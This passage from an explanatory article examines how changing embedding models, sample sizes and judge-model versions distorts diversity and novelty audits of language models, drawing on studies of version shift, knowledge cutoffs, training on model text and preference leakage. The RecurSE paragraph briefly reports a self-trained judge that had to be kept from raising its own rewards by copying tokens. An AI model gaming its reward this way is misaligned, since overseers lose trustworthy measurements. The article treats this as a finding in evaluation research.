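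Research on image models includes a large set of human judgments of diversity, which these text comparisons mostly lack. Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 annotations in which people compared sets of images from five text-to-image models. They computed Vendi scores for the same sets under several embedding models. The set with the higher score was the one people had judged more diverse about 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time when people had counted clearly more variants in one set than in the other. On the full data, agreement with people's judgments did not differ significantly between embedding models.

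The resulting rankings of the five image models never contradicted each other, but they contained different ties. With embeddings from the image classifier Inception, Google's Imagen 3 scored significantly higher than Flux 1.1, and the two older models, Muse 2.2 and Imagen 2.5, were tied. With one of the embeddings that combined the image with the name of the attribute, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were tied, and Muse 2.2 scored significantly higher than Imagen 2.5. In an audit, upgrading the embedding model could similarly change a "significant decline" to "no significant change", which readers could easily mistake for a recovery.

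Here too, coarse comparisons are more reliable than fine ones. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) compared real and generated images under four embedding models, and the real images were at least as diverse as the generated ones under all four.

An earlier case shows that most embedding models can give the same misleading result. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) examined an image generator called DiT at two settings of guidance, which controls how closely an image follows its requested category. With strong guidance, the images within a category looked much more alike. Yet when Stein and colleagues computed one Vendi score over all categories together, almost all embedding models gave the strongly guided version the higher score. When they computed the score within each category, the strongly guided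 version scored lower consistently across embedding models. The pooled score had mostly measured how distinct the categories were, so both the misleading majority and the disagreement among embedding models came from the pooling as much as from the embeddings. An audit that scores each prompt separately avoids this error.

### Why sample size belongs to the instrument

The number of outputs per prompt affects the Vendi score even if the language model and the embedding model stay the same. The equal-similarity formula from above shows by how much:

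| Outputs per prompt | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score at similarity 0.3 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 44.8 |
| Vendi score at similarity 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Dispersion is 0.7 throughout the upper row and 0.3 throughout the lower row. A larger sample makes dispersion more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, because it is an average over pairs. The Vendi score rises with sample size because each additional output that differs from the others adds to the count.

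The table also shows that sample size changes the effect of a new embedding model. If the new model raises similarities from 0.3 to 0.7, the Vendi score falls by 58% with ten outputs and by 84% with 100. Crossed scoring therefore needs the same number of outputs under both versions, and a conversion estimated with ten outputs per prompt won't be valid for 50.

In practice the rise has to stop somewhere. With cosine similarity, a matrix built from vectors with d dimensions has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so the Vendi score cannot exceed d however many outputs the auditor collects. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, studied how quickly the score approaches the value it would have with unlimited samples. They proved that, for cosine similarity, a number of samples proportional to d is enough. To state their bound for a confidence of 1 − δ, let m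 be the sample size n divided by 8 log(2/δ), which is n/29.5 for 95% confidence. The logarithm of the score then differs from its limit by at most

$$\sqrt{d/m}\cdot\log(md/4)$$

provided that m is at least 4e², which requires about 870 samples for 95% confidence. The guarantee does not cover an audit with ten outputs per prompt at all. It is also too loose to serve as an error bar at ordinary sample sizes, but it does show that a higher-dimensional embedding model can need more samples.

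In their experiments, the score converged faster than the bound guarantees. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, with 768-dimensional embeddings, it had almost stopped changing by 5,000 images. When they replaced cosine similarity with a Gaussian function, which makes similarity fall off with squared distance and does not limit the number of directions to 768, the score was still rising at 20,000. Larger samples were impractical because the computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of n. The similarity function therefore affects both the score and the sample size needed to estimate it.

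More dimensions do not necessarily disrupt comparisons between sets. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested diversity measures on simulated data with 256 to 4,096 dimensions. The Vendi score met the benchmark's standard for good performance at all five sizes, while mean pairwise distance (the same quantity as dispersion) fell short at 256 and 1,024. Simulated points don't reproduce how real embedding models represent topic or style, so the result applies only to the number of dimensions.

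Ospanov and Farnia offer two ways to reduce the dependence on sample size. The first is to use a Vendi score of order 2 or higher, which converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. However, the 100 jokes from the earlier example score only 1.06 at order 2, against 1.18 at order 1, so the loss of the rare jokes would be even harder to notice. The second is the truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the weight of the rest equally among them. It needs a number of samples proportional to t, but truncation doesn't change the score of a set with fewer than t outputs, and most sets in an audit are that small unless t is very small.

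For an audit with 10 or 50 outputs per prompt, the practical solution is to keep that number fixed and treat the score as a property of a set of that size. Dividing the score by the number of outputs isn't enough to correct for set size. In the upper row of the table, the result would still fall from 0.86 for five outputs to 0.77 for ten, 0.54 for fifty and 0.45 for a hundred.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) controls for both sample size and text length when comparing early and late phases of long exchanges between language models. It cuts the messages into 16-token blocks, draws the same number of blocks from each phase, and divides the Vendi score by the number of blocks. The average over 200 random draws fell from 0.716 in the early phase to 0.696 in the late phase. If the numbers of blocks had been unequal, sample size alone could have produced a difference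 that small.

After a change of sample size, an auditor can continue the old series with rarefaction, the ecologists' term for repeatedly drawing equal-sized samples. If the audit moves from 10 to 50 outputs per prompt, the auditor can draw many random sets of 10 from each new 50 and average their scores. But if the archive holds only 10 outputs per prompt for an early generation, the auditor can't compute its score for 50 without new outputs.

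## What a new judge model does to a novelty rating

Auditors plot a judge's ratings directly, without computing a similarity matrix. If an auditor has a judge rate 500 stories for novelty and repeats the request with the judge's next version, the average will probably change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested judges on research proposals and found that newer ones are not simply stricter, contrary to a common assumption. They also found that two judges can give similar averages while rating individual texts very differently.

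### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a short formula for the score of a text x:

$$s(x)=g(w\cdot z(x)+b)$$

Here z(x) lists assessments of the text on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, and the offset b sets how lenient or strict the judge is overall. The increasing function g turns the total into a score, so a higher total never gets a lower score.

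The same formula can describe a judge that rates only novelty, if the criteria are different aspects of novelty. Suppose a judge looks at how unusual a story's premise is and how unusual its wording is. The old version counts the premise twice and the wording once. The last three columns show three possible successors, each of which changes one part of the formula:

| Story | Premise | Wording | Old judge | Origin change: b falls by 2 | Order change: wording counts twice, premise once | Resolution change: g is almost flat |
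|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | | | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

An origin change shifts every score but keeps the stories in the same order. In this example, every story loses exactly 2 points. If g is curved, for instance because scores bunch up near the top of the scale, some stories can lose more than others, but the order stays the same.

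In an order change, the weights shift from one criterion to another. Stories A to D now rank in reverse, although the average is still 5.4. No conversion table can undo this, because stories with the same old score can get different new scores. A story that scores 2 for premise and 0 for wording would get 4 from the old judge, the same as story B, but the new judge would give it 2 and story B 5.

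In a resolution change, the scores stop distinguishing texts. The last column shows each old score multiplied by 0.1, increased by 4.7 and then rounded. Four of the five stories end up with a 5, but the average falls by only 0.2.

Suppose generation 1 wrote stories C and D, and generation 2 wrote A and B. Under the old judge, the average novelty rating falls from 5.5 for generation 1 to 3.5 for generation 2. After the origin change, it also falls by 2 points, from 3.5 to 1.5. After the order change, it rises from 3.5 to 5.5, and after the resolution change, it stays at 5.

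### The same proposals under old and new judges

Zhang and Yang's preprint covers three pairs of open models used as judges: Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Because anyone can download these models, the researchers could keep each version's weights fixed. They had the models score 348 proposals based on machine learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which they had human reviewers' scores and confirmed weaknesses. Before each stage, they preregistered the prompts, settings and analysis scripts so that they could not choose their main tests after seeing the results. They labelled the analyses they added later as exploratory.

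They measured the average shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. Turnover is the share of the top 30% of proposals that changes when the new judge makes the selection. These results leave out 48 proposals that Zhang and Yang had set aside as reference material:

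| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| τ between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| τ between two runs of the same version (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| Turnover of the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Two of the three new judges were clearly more lenient, and Gemma's small shift toward strictness could be chance. Zhang and Yang also compared two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 220 proposals, whereas DeepSeek's larger v4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one on the 48 reference proposals. An auditor therefore can't correct for a new judge by guessing whether it will be stricter or more lenient.

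Changes in the rankings have to be compared with rerun noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and even a single version did not rank the proposals the same way twice. Qwen's τ of 0.61 between versions is only slightly below the 0.70 and 0.68 for repeated runs of the same version. About a quarter of its top 30% also changed between such runs, so most of the 37% turnover between versions would have happened without an upgrade. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen upgrade as mainly an origin change.

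Zhang and Yang class Gemma as an order change, even though its average score hardly moved. They do so partly because the new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated third. A judge that merely spread its scores more widely would also lower the weak proposals and raise the strong ones, but that explanation is unlikely. The best straight-line conversion from old to new scores, which would have corrected for a wider spread, removed less than 8% of the variation in the differences between old and new scores for individual proposals. Those differences weren't just noise, because they largely recurred when Zhang and Yang scored the proposals again, with a correlation of 0.81.

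The new Gemma was also the better judge by an outside standard. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. As with Perspective API, an improved instrument can still produce scores that aren't comparable with the old ones.

Replacing a judge with a model from another family usually changed the novelty ratings more than replacing it with one from the same family. Across the twelve cross-family pairs, the median τ was 0.30 and the average ratings differed by up to 1.6 SD.

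The formula assumes that both versions assess a text the same way on each criterion and differ only in how they turn the assessments into a score. To check this, Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' written rationales for each proposal. Among proposals whose score had changed by at least a point, the rationales agreed in substance for 46% with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. No human checked these comparisons, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an upgrade often changes the assessments z(x) as well as the weights.

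### When almost every score is the same

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them. The average alone would have suggested only that the new judge was more lenient.

The written rationales gave no sign of this. Each discussed its particular proposal, and any two shared only about 5% of their three-word sequences on average. An auditor who checked the new judge by reading a sample of rationales would probably have approved it. The model could still tell good proposals from bad ones to some extent. When Zhang and Yang asked for a list of defects without a score, version 3.2 listed an average of 8.0 for sound proposals and 8.75 for flawed ones, whereas its predecessor had listed more for the sound ones, 12.5 against 11.7. The fault was in converting the assessment to a number, the step that corresponds to g in the formula.

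The reported turnover of 59% means little in this case because, with 86% of pairs tied, the rule for breaking ties largely determines which proposals count as the top 30%. A later analysis in the same paper gives a turnover range of 34% to 52% for all three upgrades. The old Mistral was also a noisy judge, with a τ of only 0.34 between its own runs.

The collapse depended on the prompt. On the 48 reference proposals, paraphrasing the prompt raised the standard deviation of the new judge's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old judge's 0.94. The old judge's scores hardly changed with the paraphrase. Changing the temperature made little difference. The collapse also depended on the type of text. When both judges rated 48 pieces of code, the new judge was much more lenient but used a range of scores, and it separated correct from faulty code almost as well as the old one. So a judge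 that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

In a diversity audit, a collapsed judge's scores would barely change over time, whatever the audited model did. Novelty judges may make only coarse distinctions even without collapsing. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) had several language models rate research ideas using a written scale and a list of related work. The models tended to avoid "not novel" and other extreme ratings, so part of the scale went largely unused.

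### Whether the same facts close the gap

If two versions of a judge disagree only because one has more information about a proposal, giving both the same facts should bring their scores together. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma. For each of 128 proposals, another language model extracted about six plain facts, such as which algorithm the proposal would modify and which datasets it would use. Both versions then scored the proposal with the facts attached. In a placebo condition, they received general statements about the research field instead.

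| Gap between old and new judge | No added facts | Facts about the proposal | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gemma | 0.26 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.15 SD |

Attaching the real facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD on average, which is compatible with no effect, and attaching irrelevant ones narrowed it more. The small improvement therefore seems to come from attaching any list of statements, regardless of content. Most of the gap remained for both Qwen and Gemma with the real facts attached.

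The facts given to the judges mostly restated the proposals and covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had found. Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of actual weaknesses, which seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen but not for Gemma or Mistral. Neither test gave the judges the earlier literature, which a novelty rating depends on. The experiment makes it unlikely that the two versions differed just because one had overlooked basic details of the text. It doesn't show what would happen if both had the same knowledge of earlier work.

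### Response pairs and student essays

Two other preprints replaced the judge while keeping the texts fixed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) mostly used pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. They compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, a commercial model. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter models. On one dataset, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

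A replacement judge can change novelty ratings even if its accuracy is similar to the old judge's. Two judges that each agree with people on 80% of pairs may make the same mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree with each other on 40% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy alone can't identify why a result changed after a switch to a new judge.

They also found differences between judges that could change how texts rank. Their measure of bias toward responses with meaningless padding was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. If an audited model's answers grew longer over successive generations, switching from a judge like the Qwen3 model to one like the MiniMax releases could lower the recent scores more than the early ones.

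Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the shift in the scores themselves. This is the work of a single independent researcher. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays, written by students preparing for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times. Five comparisons involve an older and a newer model from the same company:

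| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. An auditor who always used the latest Sonnet would have seen the same essays' scores improve by 45 points and then worsen by 133. The second change is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores.

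The correlations with human scores hardly changed, because correlation ignores a shift that affects all essays equally. Checking only correlation would have missed the largest change in the table. Sunkavalli had preregistered the hypothesis that agreement with people would stay the same while the scores shifted. Contrary to that hypothesis, a measure of agreement that also penalises differences in score level changed in four of the five comparisons.

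The stable correlations don't prove that these were pure origin changes either, because two judges that each correlate with human ratings at only about 0.5 can still rank many essays differently. Sunkavalli also used the judges through Amazon's servers, so a shift may come partly from how Amazon ran the models.

As with Mistral, the difference depended on the type of text. Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on four sets of English essays, by an average of about 3% of the score range. The English comparison is less certain because the judges' strictness ranking changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the instructions.

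### The nearest test of novelty ratings

None of these three studies had judges rate novelty alone, and none used outputs from successive generations of a language model. No published study seems to have rescored one archive of such outputs for novelty with successive judge versions. Applying the results above to diversity audits is therefore an inference. It is reasonable to expect shifts in audits too, since they appeared for proposals, essays and code, but their size and direction depended on the material.

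The closest evidence comes from *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), which uses 299 research ideas from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Most of an idea's reviewers had praised its novelty in 154 cases and disputed it in the other 145, and none of that idea's reviewers had taken the opposite view. Six judges, including successive versions of Claude Opus and GPT, then classified each idea as novel or not novel. The numbers below measure their accuracy as F1 scores averaged over the two classes, where 100 is perfect. The second prompt leaves out a warning not to credit trivial combinations of known methods.

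| Change of judge | Full prompt | Prompt without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 70.7 to 80.5 | 72.4 to 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 75.2 to 64.4 | 69.2 to 71.6 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 64.4 to 66.6 | 71.6 to 76.6 |

GPT-5.2 was much worse at this task than its predecessor with the full prompt, but slightly better without the warning. An auditor who tests a new judge with one prompt can't assume that the result will hold for another.

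A single version of a judge model also gave different verdicts when the prompt changed. Sternlicht and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of ideas, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which was novel. The judge changed its answer on 56% of the pairs when they told it that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not novel.

The study was not a test of version changes, and it reports each version's accuracy but not how often each called an idea novel. The published scores therefore don't show whether GPT-5.2 applied a stricter or looser standard throughout, which would be an origin change, or ranked the ideas differently.

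The dates rule out the possibility that the judge versions differed because some had learned the answers in training. All six judges' training data ended before the submission deadline, and the reviews came out even later, so none had an obvious chance to learn the answers. This is rarely true in a long-running audit.

### Novelty depends on what the judge knows

A novelty rating can change because time has passed, though a grammar rating should not. Suppose that in 2024 an audited model suggests a café where customers pay by telling a story. Judge A, whose training data end that year, rates the suggestion 5 out of 5. In 2025, a chain of such cafés opens and thousands of articles describe it. Judge B, whose training data include those articles, rates the same suggestion 2.

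Whether the lower rating is an error depends on what the auditor wants to measure. If it is whether the idea was new when the model produced it, judge B is wrong, because its rating relies on hindsight. If it is whether the idea is new compared with everything known today, both ratings can be right, because "today" is a later date for judge B. The prompt "How novel is this idea?" doesn't specify which is meant. In both cases the rating of an unchanged text moved because of the judge, so the change counts as instrument drift.

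For an audit over generations, novelty at the time of release is the fairer question, since a model shouldn't lose points for an idea that became common later. But a single judge may be unable to answer it for the whole series. Suppose that half of generation 1's ideas were new at its release and 40% of generation 2's were new at its own. Judge A's training ended just before the first release and judge B's just before the second. Assume that each judge recognises every idea published before its training ended and no later ones:

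| Share of ideas rated new | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New at the time of release | 50% | 40% |
| Judge A | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 40% | 40% |

Judge A overrates generation 2, because a tenth of that generation's ideas repeat things published after judge A's training ended. Judge B underrates generation 1, because other people published a tenth of its ideas after it produced them. Each judge therefore rates the two generations equally and misses the decline. Comparing judge A's rating of generation 1 with judge B's rating of generation 2 would give the right answer here, but only because the judges differ only in their knowledge. With real judges, that comparison would mix the decline with any differences between the judges' scales in origin, order or resolution.

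Overlaps like the one in the café case can be common in a busy research field. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 research proposals, each starting from a recent, much-cited paper. Another model compared them with the literature before and after March 2026. In 407 proposals, about one in seven, at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. The comparison relied on a language model's labels. Its topics were also unusually active, so the share would probably be lower for stories or gift ideas.

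Actual judges don't recognise everything in their training data, and the effect of recognition on their ratings is hard to isolate. When Zhang and Yang asked their judges to identify the papers behind the proposals, Qwen 3.6 identified 29% and Qwen 3.5 identified 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was 0.155 SD larger for recognised proposals, but Zhang and Yang acknowledge that this result is weak because those proposals were also older and better rated. The scores also didn't measure novelty. Knowing that a proposal became a successful paper could raise an overall rating while lowering a novelty rating.

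An auditor can make the comparison explicit by giving the judge a dated set of earlier texts. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) defines an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one central respect, such as its purpose or mechanism. Adding papers to the set can therefore make a novel idea count as old, but never the reverse. Liu and colleagues disguised published papers as new proposals and asked several systems to check them against a collection of earlier papers. The correct verdict for the same text was "not novel" when the collection contained the original paper and "novel" after they removed it.

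When a novelty rating compares an idea with earlier texts, those texts become part of the instrument. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, bases 70% of its novelty score on an idea's similarity to papers found through an online search service and 30% on a language model's own estimate. If the search service adds a close match, the score can fall even though the model and the prompt are the same. To prevent this, an auditor would have to store a copy of the papers being searched or limit every search to papers published before a fixed date.

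Even when the collection is fixed, the rating depends partly on how the judge interprets it. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five related abstracts per idea, all from before the submission deadline, and accuracy improved little or not at all for most judges. One judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel. After it received papers that each presented one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing parts.

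A recent judge may also recognise later publications that the collection leaves out. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by using only judges whose training had ended before the relevant papers appeared. An auditor who rescores five-year-old outputs with a current judge doesn't have that option. The auditor can instruct the judge to ignore everything published since, but would need to test whether the instruction works.

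## Instruments trained on the texts they measure

A recent judge model may have been trained on publications that came out after the ideas it rates. Judge and embedding models may also have been trained on outputs of the model they are used to audit. Training on those outputs could make an instrument adapt as the outputs narrow and fail to detect the change, but it could also make the instrument report more diversity than before.

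### How model text enters an instrument

Web text is the most indirect route. Developers train embedding models on large collections of web pages, and language models wrote some of those pages. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained its embedding model of that name. The first stage used pairs of titles and passages from a billion-scale web corpus. The description doesn't give the share of model-written text.

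Developers also deliberately train embedding models on text written by language models. An embedding model learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a passage that answers it, and language models now write many of these pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, had the language model Qwen3-32B produce about 150 million pairs for Alibaba's embedding models. To create search queries, Qwen3-32B received documents from Qwen3's own training corpus and wrote what different kinds of users might ask about them. The second training stage reused about 12 million of the pairs, selected for a cosine similarity above 0.7.

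Google used its language model Gemini to write queries for web passages and to generate data sets of reviews. It also used Gemini to remove bad examples from human-annotated data and to help choose "hard negatives", passages that resemble the right answer to a query but don't answer it. Training pushes the embeddings of these passages away from the query's embedding. Gemini therefore influenced which differences between texts the embedding model learned to detect, even where people had written the texts.

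The third route is through the embedding model's initial weights. Qwen3 Embedding starts from the weights of Qwen3 and Gemini Embedding from those of Gemini, so each inherits what the language model learned from its training text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's successor model, which keeps this design. An auditor who scores Gemini's outputs with either Google embedding model is using a model closely related to the one under audit.

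An unrelated embedding model can also lose its independence through later fine-tuning. BGE-M3 shares no ancestry with the language models that Davey and colleagues audited, but *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes fine-tuning it on synthetic data. The fine-tuned model would be a new version of the instrument with a different training history.

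Judges are language models, and some developers fine-tune them further on model-written answers or ratings. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes two such methods: Self-Taught Evaluators, which learn from model-generated comparisons without human data, and Meta-Rewarding, in which a model critiques its own evaluations.

### The circularity argument

The argument that contamination hides a loss of diversity has three premises and a conclusion:

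1. The audited model's outputs become narrower.
2. The next instrument learns from those outputs.
3. It becomes worse at distinguishing the kinds of answer that are now rare in its training data.
4. The diversity score therefore misses the loss.

The audit is supposed to find out whether the first premise is true, so it is fair to assume it here, although researchers disagree about how much narrowing to expect from training on model text.

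A weak form of the second premise is well supported, since both embedding teams trained on model text. For the argument to hold, that text must also come from the narrowed generation, or from models that have narrowed in the same way, and make up enough of the training data to crowd out the rest. Neither condition is established. Google also trained on human-annotated data, and both teams tried to keep their synthetic text varied. One team, for instance, had Gemini write long lists of examples and sampled from the ends because later items were more diverse.

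Such efforts don't always succeed at once. *Ruri* (2024), which describes a family of Japanese embedding models, reports that when a language model had to write a sentence that followed from a given one and then a sentence that contradicted it, many of the contradictions were at first simple negations. If an embedding model were trained only on these, its training data would include few of the ways people contradict each other.

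The third premise depends on how embedding models learn. In simplified form, the training loss for a query q and its matching passage p is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where s is cosine similarity, the p_j are passages that don't match, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the query moves closer to its own passage and away from the others. If stories of two rare kinds never appear together in this formula, this stage of training does nothing to separate them.

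The embedding model may still separate them because of what the underlying language model had already learned. Lee and colleagues report strong results even for languages with little training text, such as Macedonian. Heavy use of synthetic pairs also hasn't ruined similarity scores in general. On tests that compare a model's similarity scores with human ratings, the largest Qwen3 Embedding model scored 81.1, against 74.1 for BGE-M3 and 71.7 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. However, the three differ in much more than their use of synthetic text, and an average over ordinary sentences could hide a weakness on rare ones, so the premise is plausible but untested.

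### The opposite prediction

An instrument trained on a lot of model text might instead separate similar outputs more finely. If the six most common kinds of story make up most of the training data, the p_j will often include a story of the same kind as p, and the loss is lower when the embedding model distinguishes the two. The new instrument would then give the same outputs higher diversity scores.

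Qwen3 Embedding limits this effect. Zhang and colleagues leave a text out of the sum if its similarity exceeds the matching pair's by more than 0.1, because the text might belong with the pair. Nearly identical answers would often meet that condition, so training would not push them apart.

A small example shows how each prediction affects a score. Suppose people give ten types of answer to a prompt. Generation 1 of the audited model gives 60 answers, six of each type. Generation 2 also gives 60, but they cover only six of the types, with ten answers each. In both generations, half the answers in each of those six types use one wording and half use another. The old embedding model ignores wording and gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they are the same type and 0 if they are not. Its Vendi score is then the number of types, 10 for generation 1 and 6 for generation 2.

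One new embedding model might give all answers of the four rare types the same vector. A second might keep the ten types apart but give the two wordings of a common type a similarity of only 0.5. A third might both merge the rare types and separate the common wordings, because the same training data can be rich in common answers and poor in rare ones.

| Embedding model | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
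|---|---|---|
| Old | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| New, blurs rare types | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| New, separates wordings | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| New, does both | 8.0 | 10.5 |

The blurring model treats generation 1 as six groups with a tenth of the answers each and one group with four tenths, which gives a score of exp(0.6 log 10 + 0.4 log 2.5) ≈ 5.7. A model that separates the wordings counts each common type as 1.75 items instead of one, so generation 2 scores 6 × 1.75 ≈ 10.5.

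The circularity argument is incomplete even if all its premises hold. The blurring model still scores generation 2 correctly, because the types it confuses are no longer there. A chart that switches from the old model to the new one between the generations shows the true fall from 10 to 6. The loss disappears only when the auditor applies the usual remedy for instrument drift and rescores generation 1 with the new model, which turns the fall into a slight rise from 5.7 to 6.0.

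The model that separates wordings creates the reverse problem. The switched chart goes from 10 to 10.5 and hides the loss, while rescoring shows a fall from 14.0 to 10.5, a smaller percentage drop than under the old model. If the new model does both, the switched chart and the rescored series both rise, and only scoring generation 2 with the old model would reveal the loss.

No published experiment seems to have tested which of these happens. A direct test would train a chain of language models on each other's outputs, and train a new embedding model or judge on the text of each round. All of these instruments would then score the same human-written and model-written texts. Davey and colleagues compared only single versions of unrelated designs, though one was an embedding model related to an audited family.

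In the closest experiment on judges, *RecurSE* (2026), a judge learned from scores it had assigned to its own judgments. Three models improved on held-out tests, including medical and summarisation tasks, so a judge can learn from its own evaluations without getting worse. But the gains were bounded, and the researchers needed a separate monitor to decide when to stop training. They also had to prevent the model from raising its own rewards by copying tokens. The tests measured the accuracy of judgments, and nobody used the successive judges to score diversity.

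### Judges and the models they helped train

Contamination can also run in the other direction, from the judge to the audited model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that rate models trained on text from a language model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. Pairs of students then answered questions from two standard benchmarks, and the models that had written their training data judged which answers were better.

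Let W(A,A) be the share of comparisons that student A wins when its own teacher is the judge, and let M(A) be its average win rate over the two teachers. With the same notation for student B, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W(A,A)-M(A)}{M(A)}+\frac{W(B,B)-M(B)}{M(B)}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. If the choice of judge makes no difference, it is 0. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the results were:

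| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The favouritism was large in two of the three pairings and practically absent in the third, possibly because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences, which would leave little for the score to measure.

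When asked to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. Style and formatting seem to account for much of the effect. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

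The preference also persisted through a second round of copying, with the score still at 19% to 22% when a fine-tuned student wrote the training data for a new student. This matters for a long-running audit because a developer could pass on a judge's preferences without using any text from the judge.

The favouritism also changed with the version of the judge. For Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 23.6% when those same models judged, 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the judges being less closely related to the models that generated the data. The oldest judges may also have been less consistent, and random verdicts would push the score toward zero. In either case, upgrading the judge could raise the ratings of one generation of models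 relative to another because of which model generated its training data.

These results don't measure novelty or diversity, because the judges chose the better of two answers and never saw a set of answers from one model. Even the direction of the effect on novelty ratings is uncertain, since a judge might find a familiar style better but less novel. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage and more subjective ones, such as writing, showed more, which is a reason to expect some effect on novelty ratings. The experiment also doesn't test the circularity argument, because the students learned from models related to the judges and the judges did not learn from the students.

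### When the diversity score is the training reward

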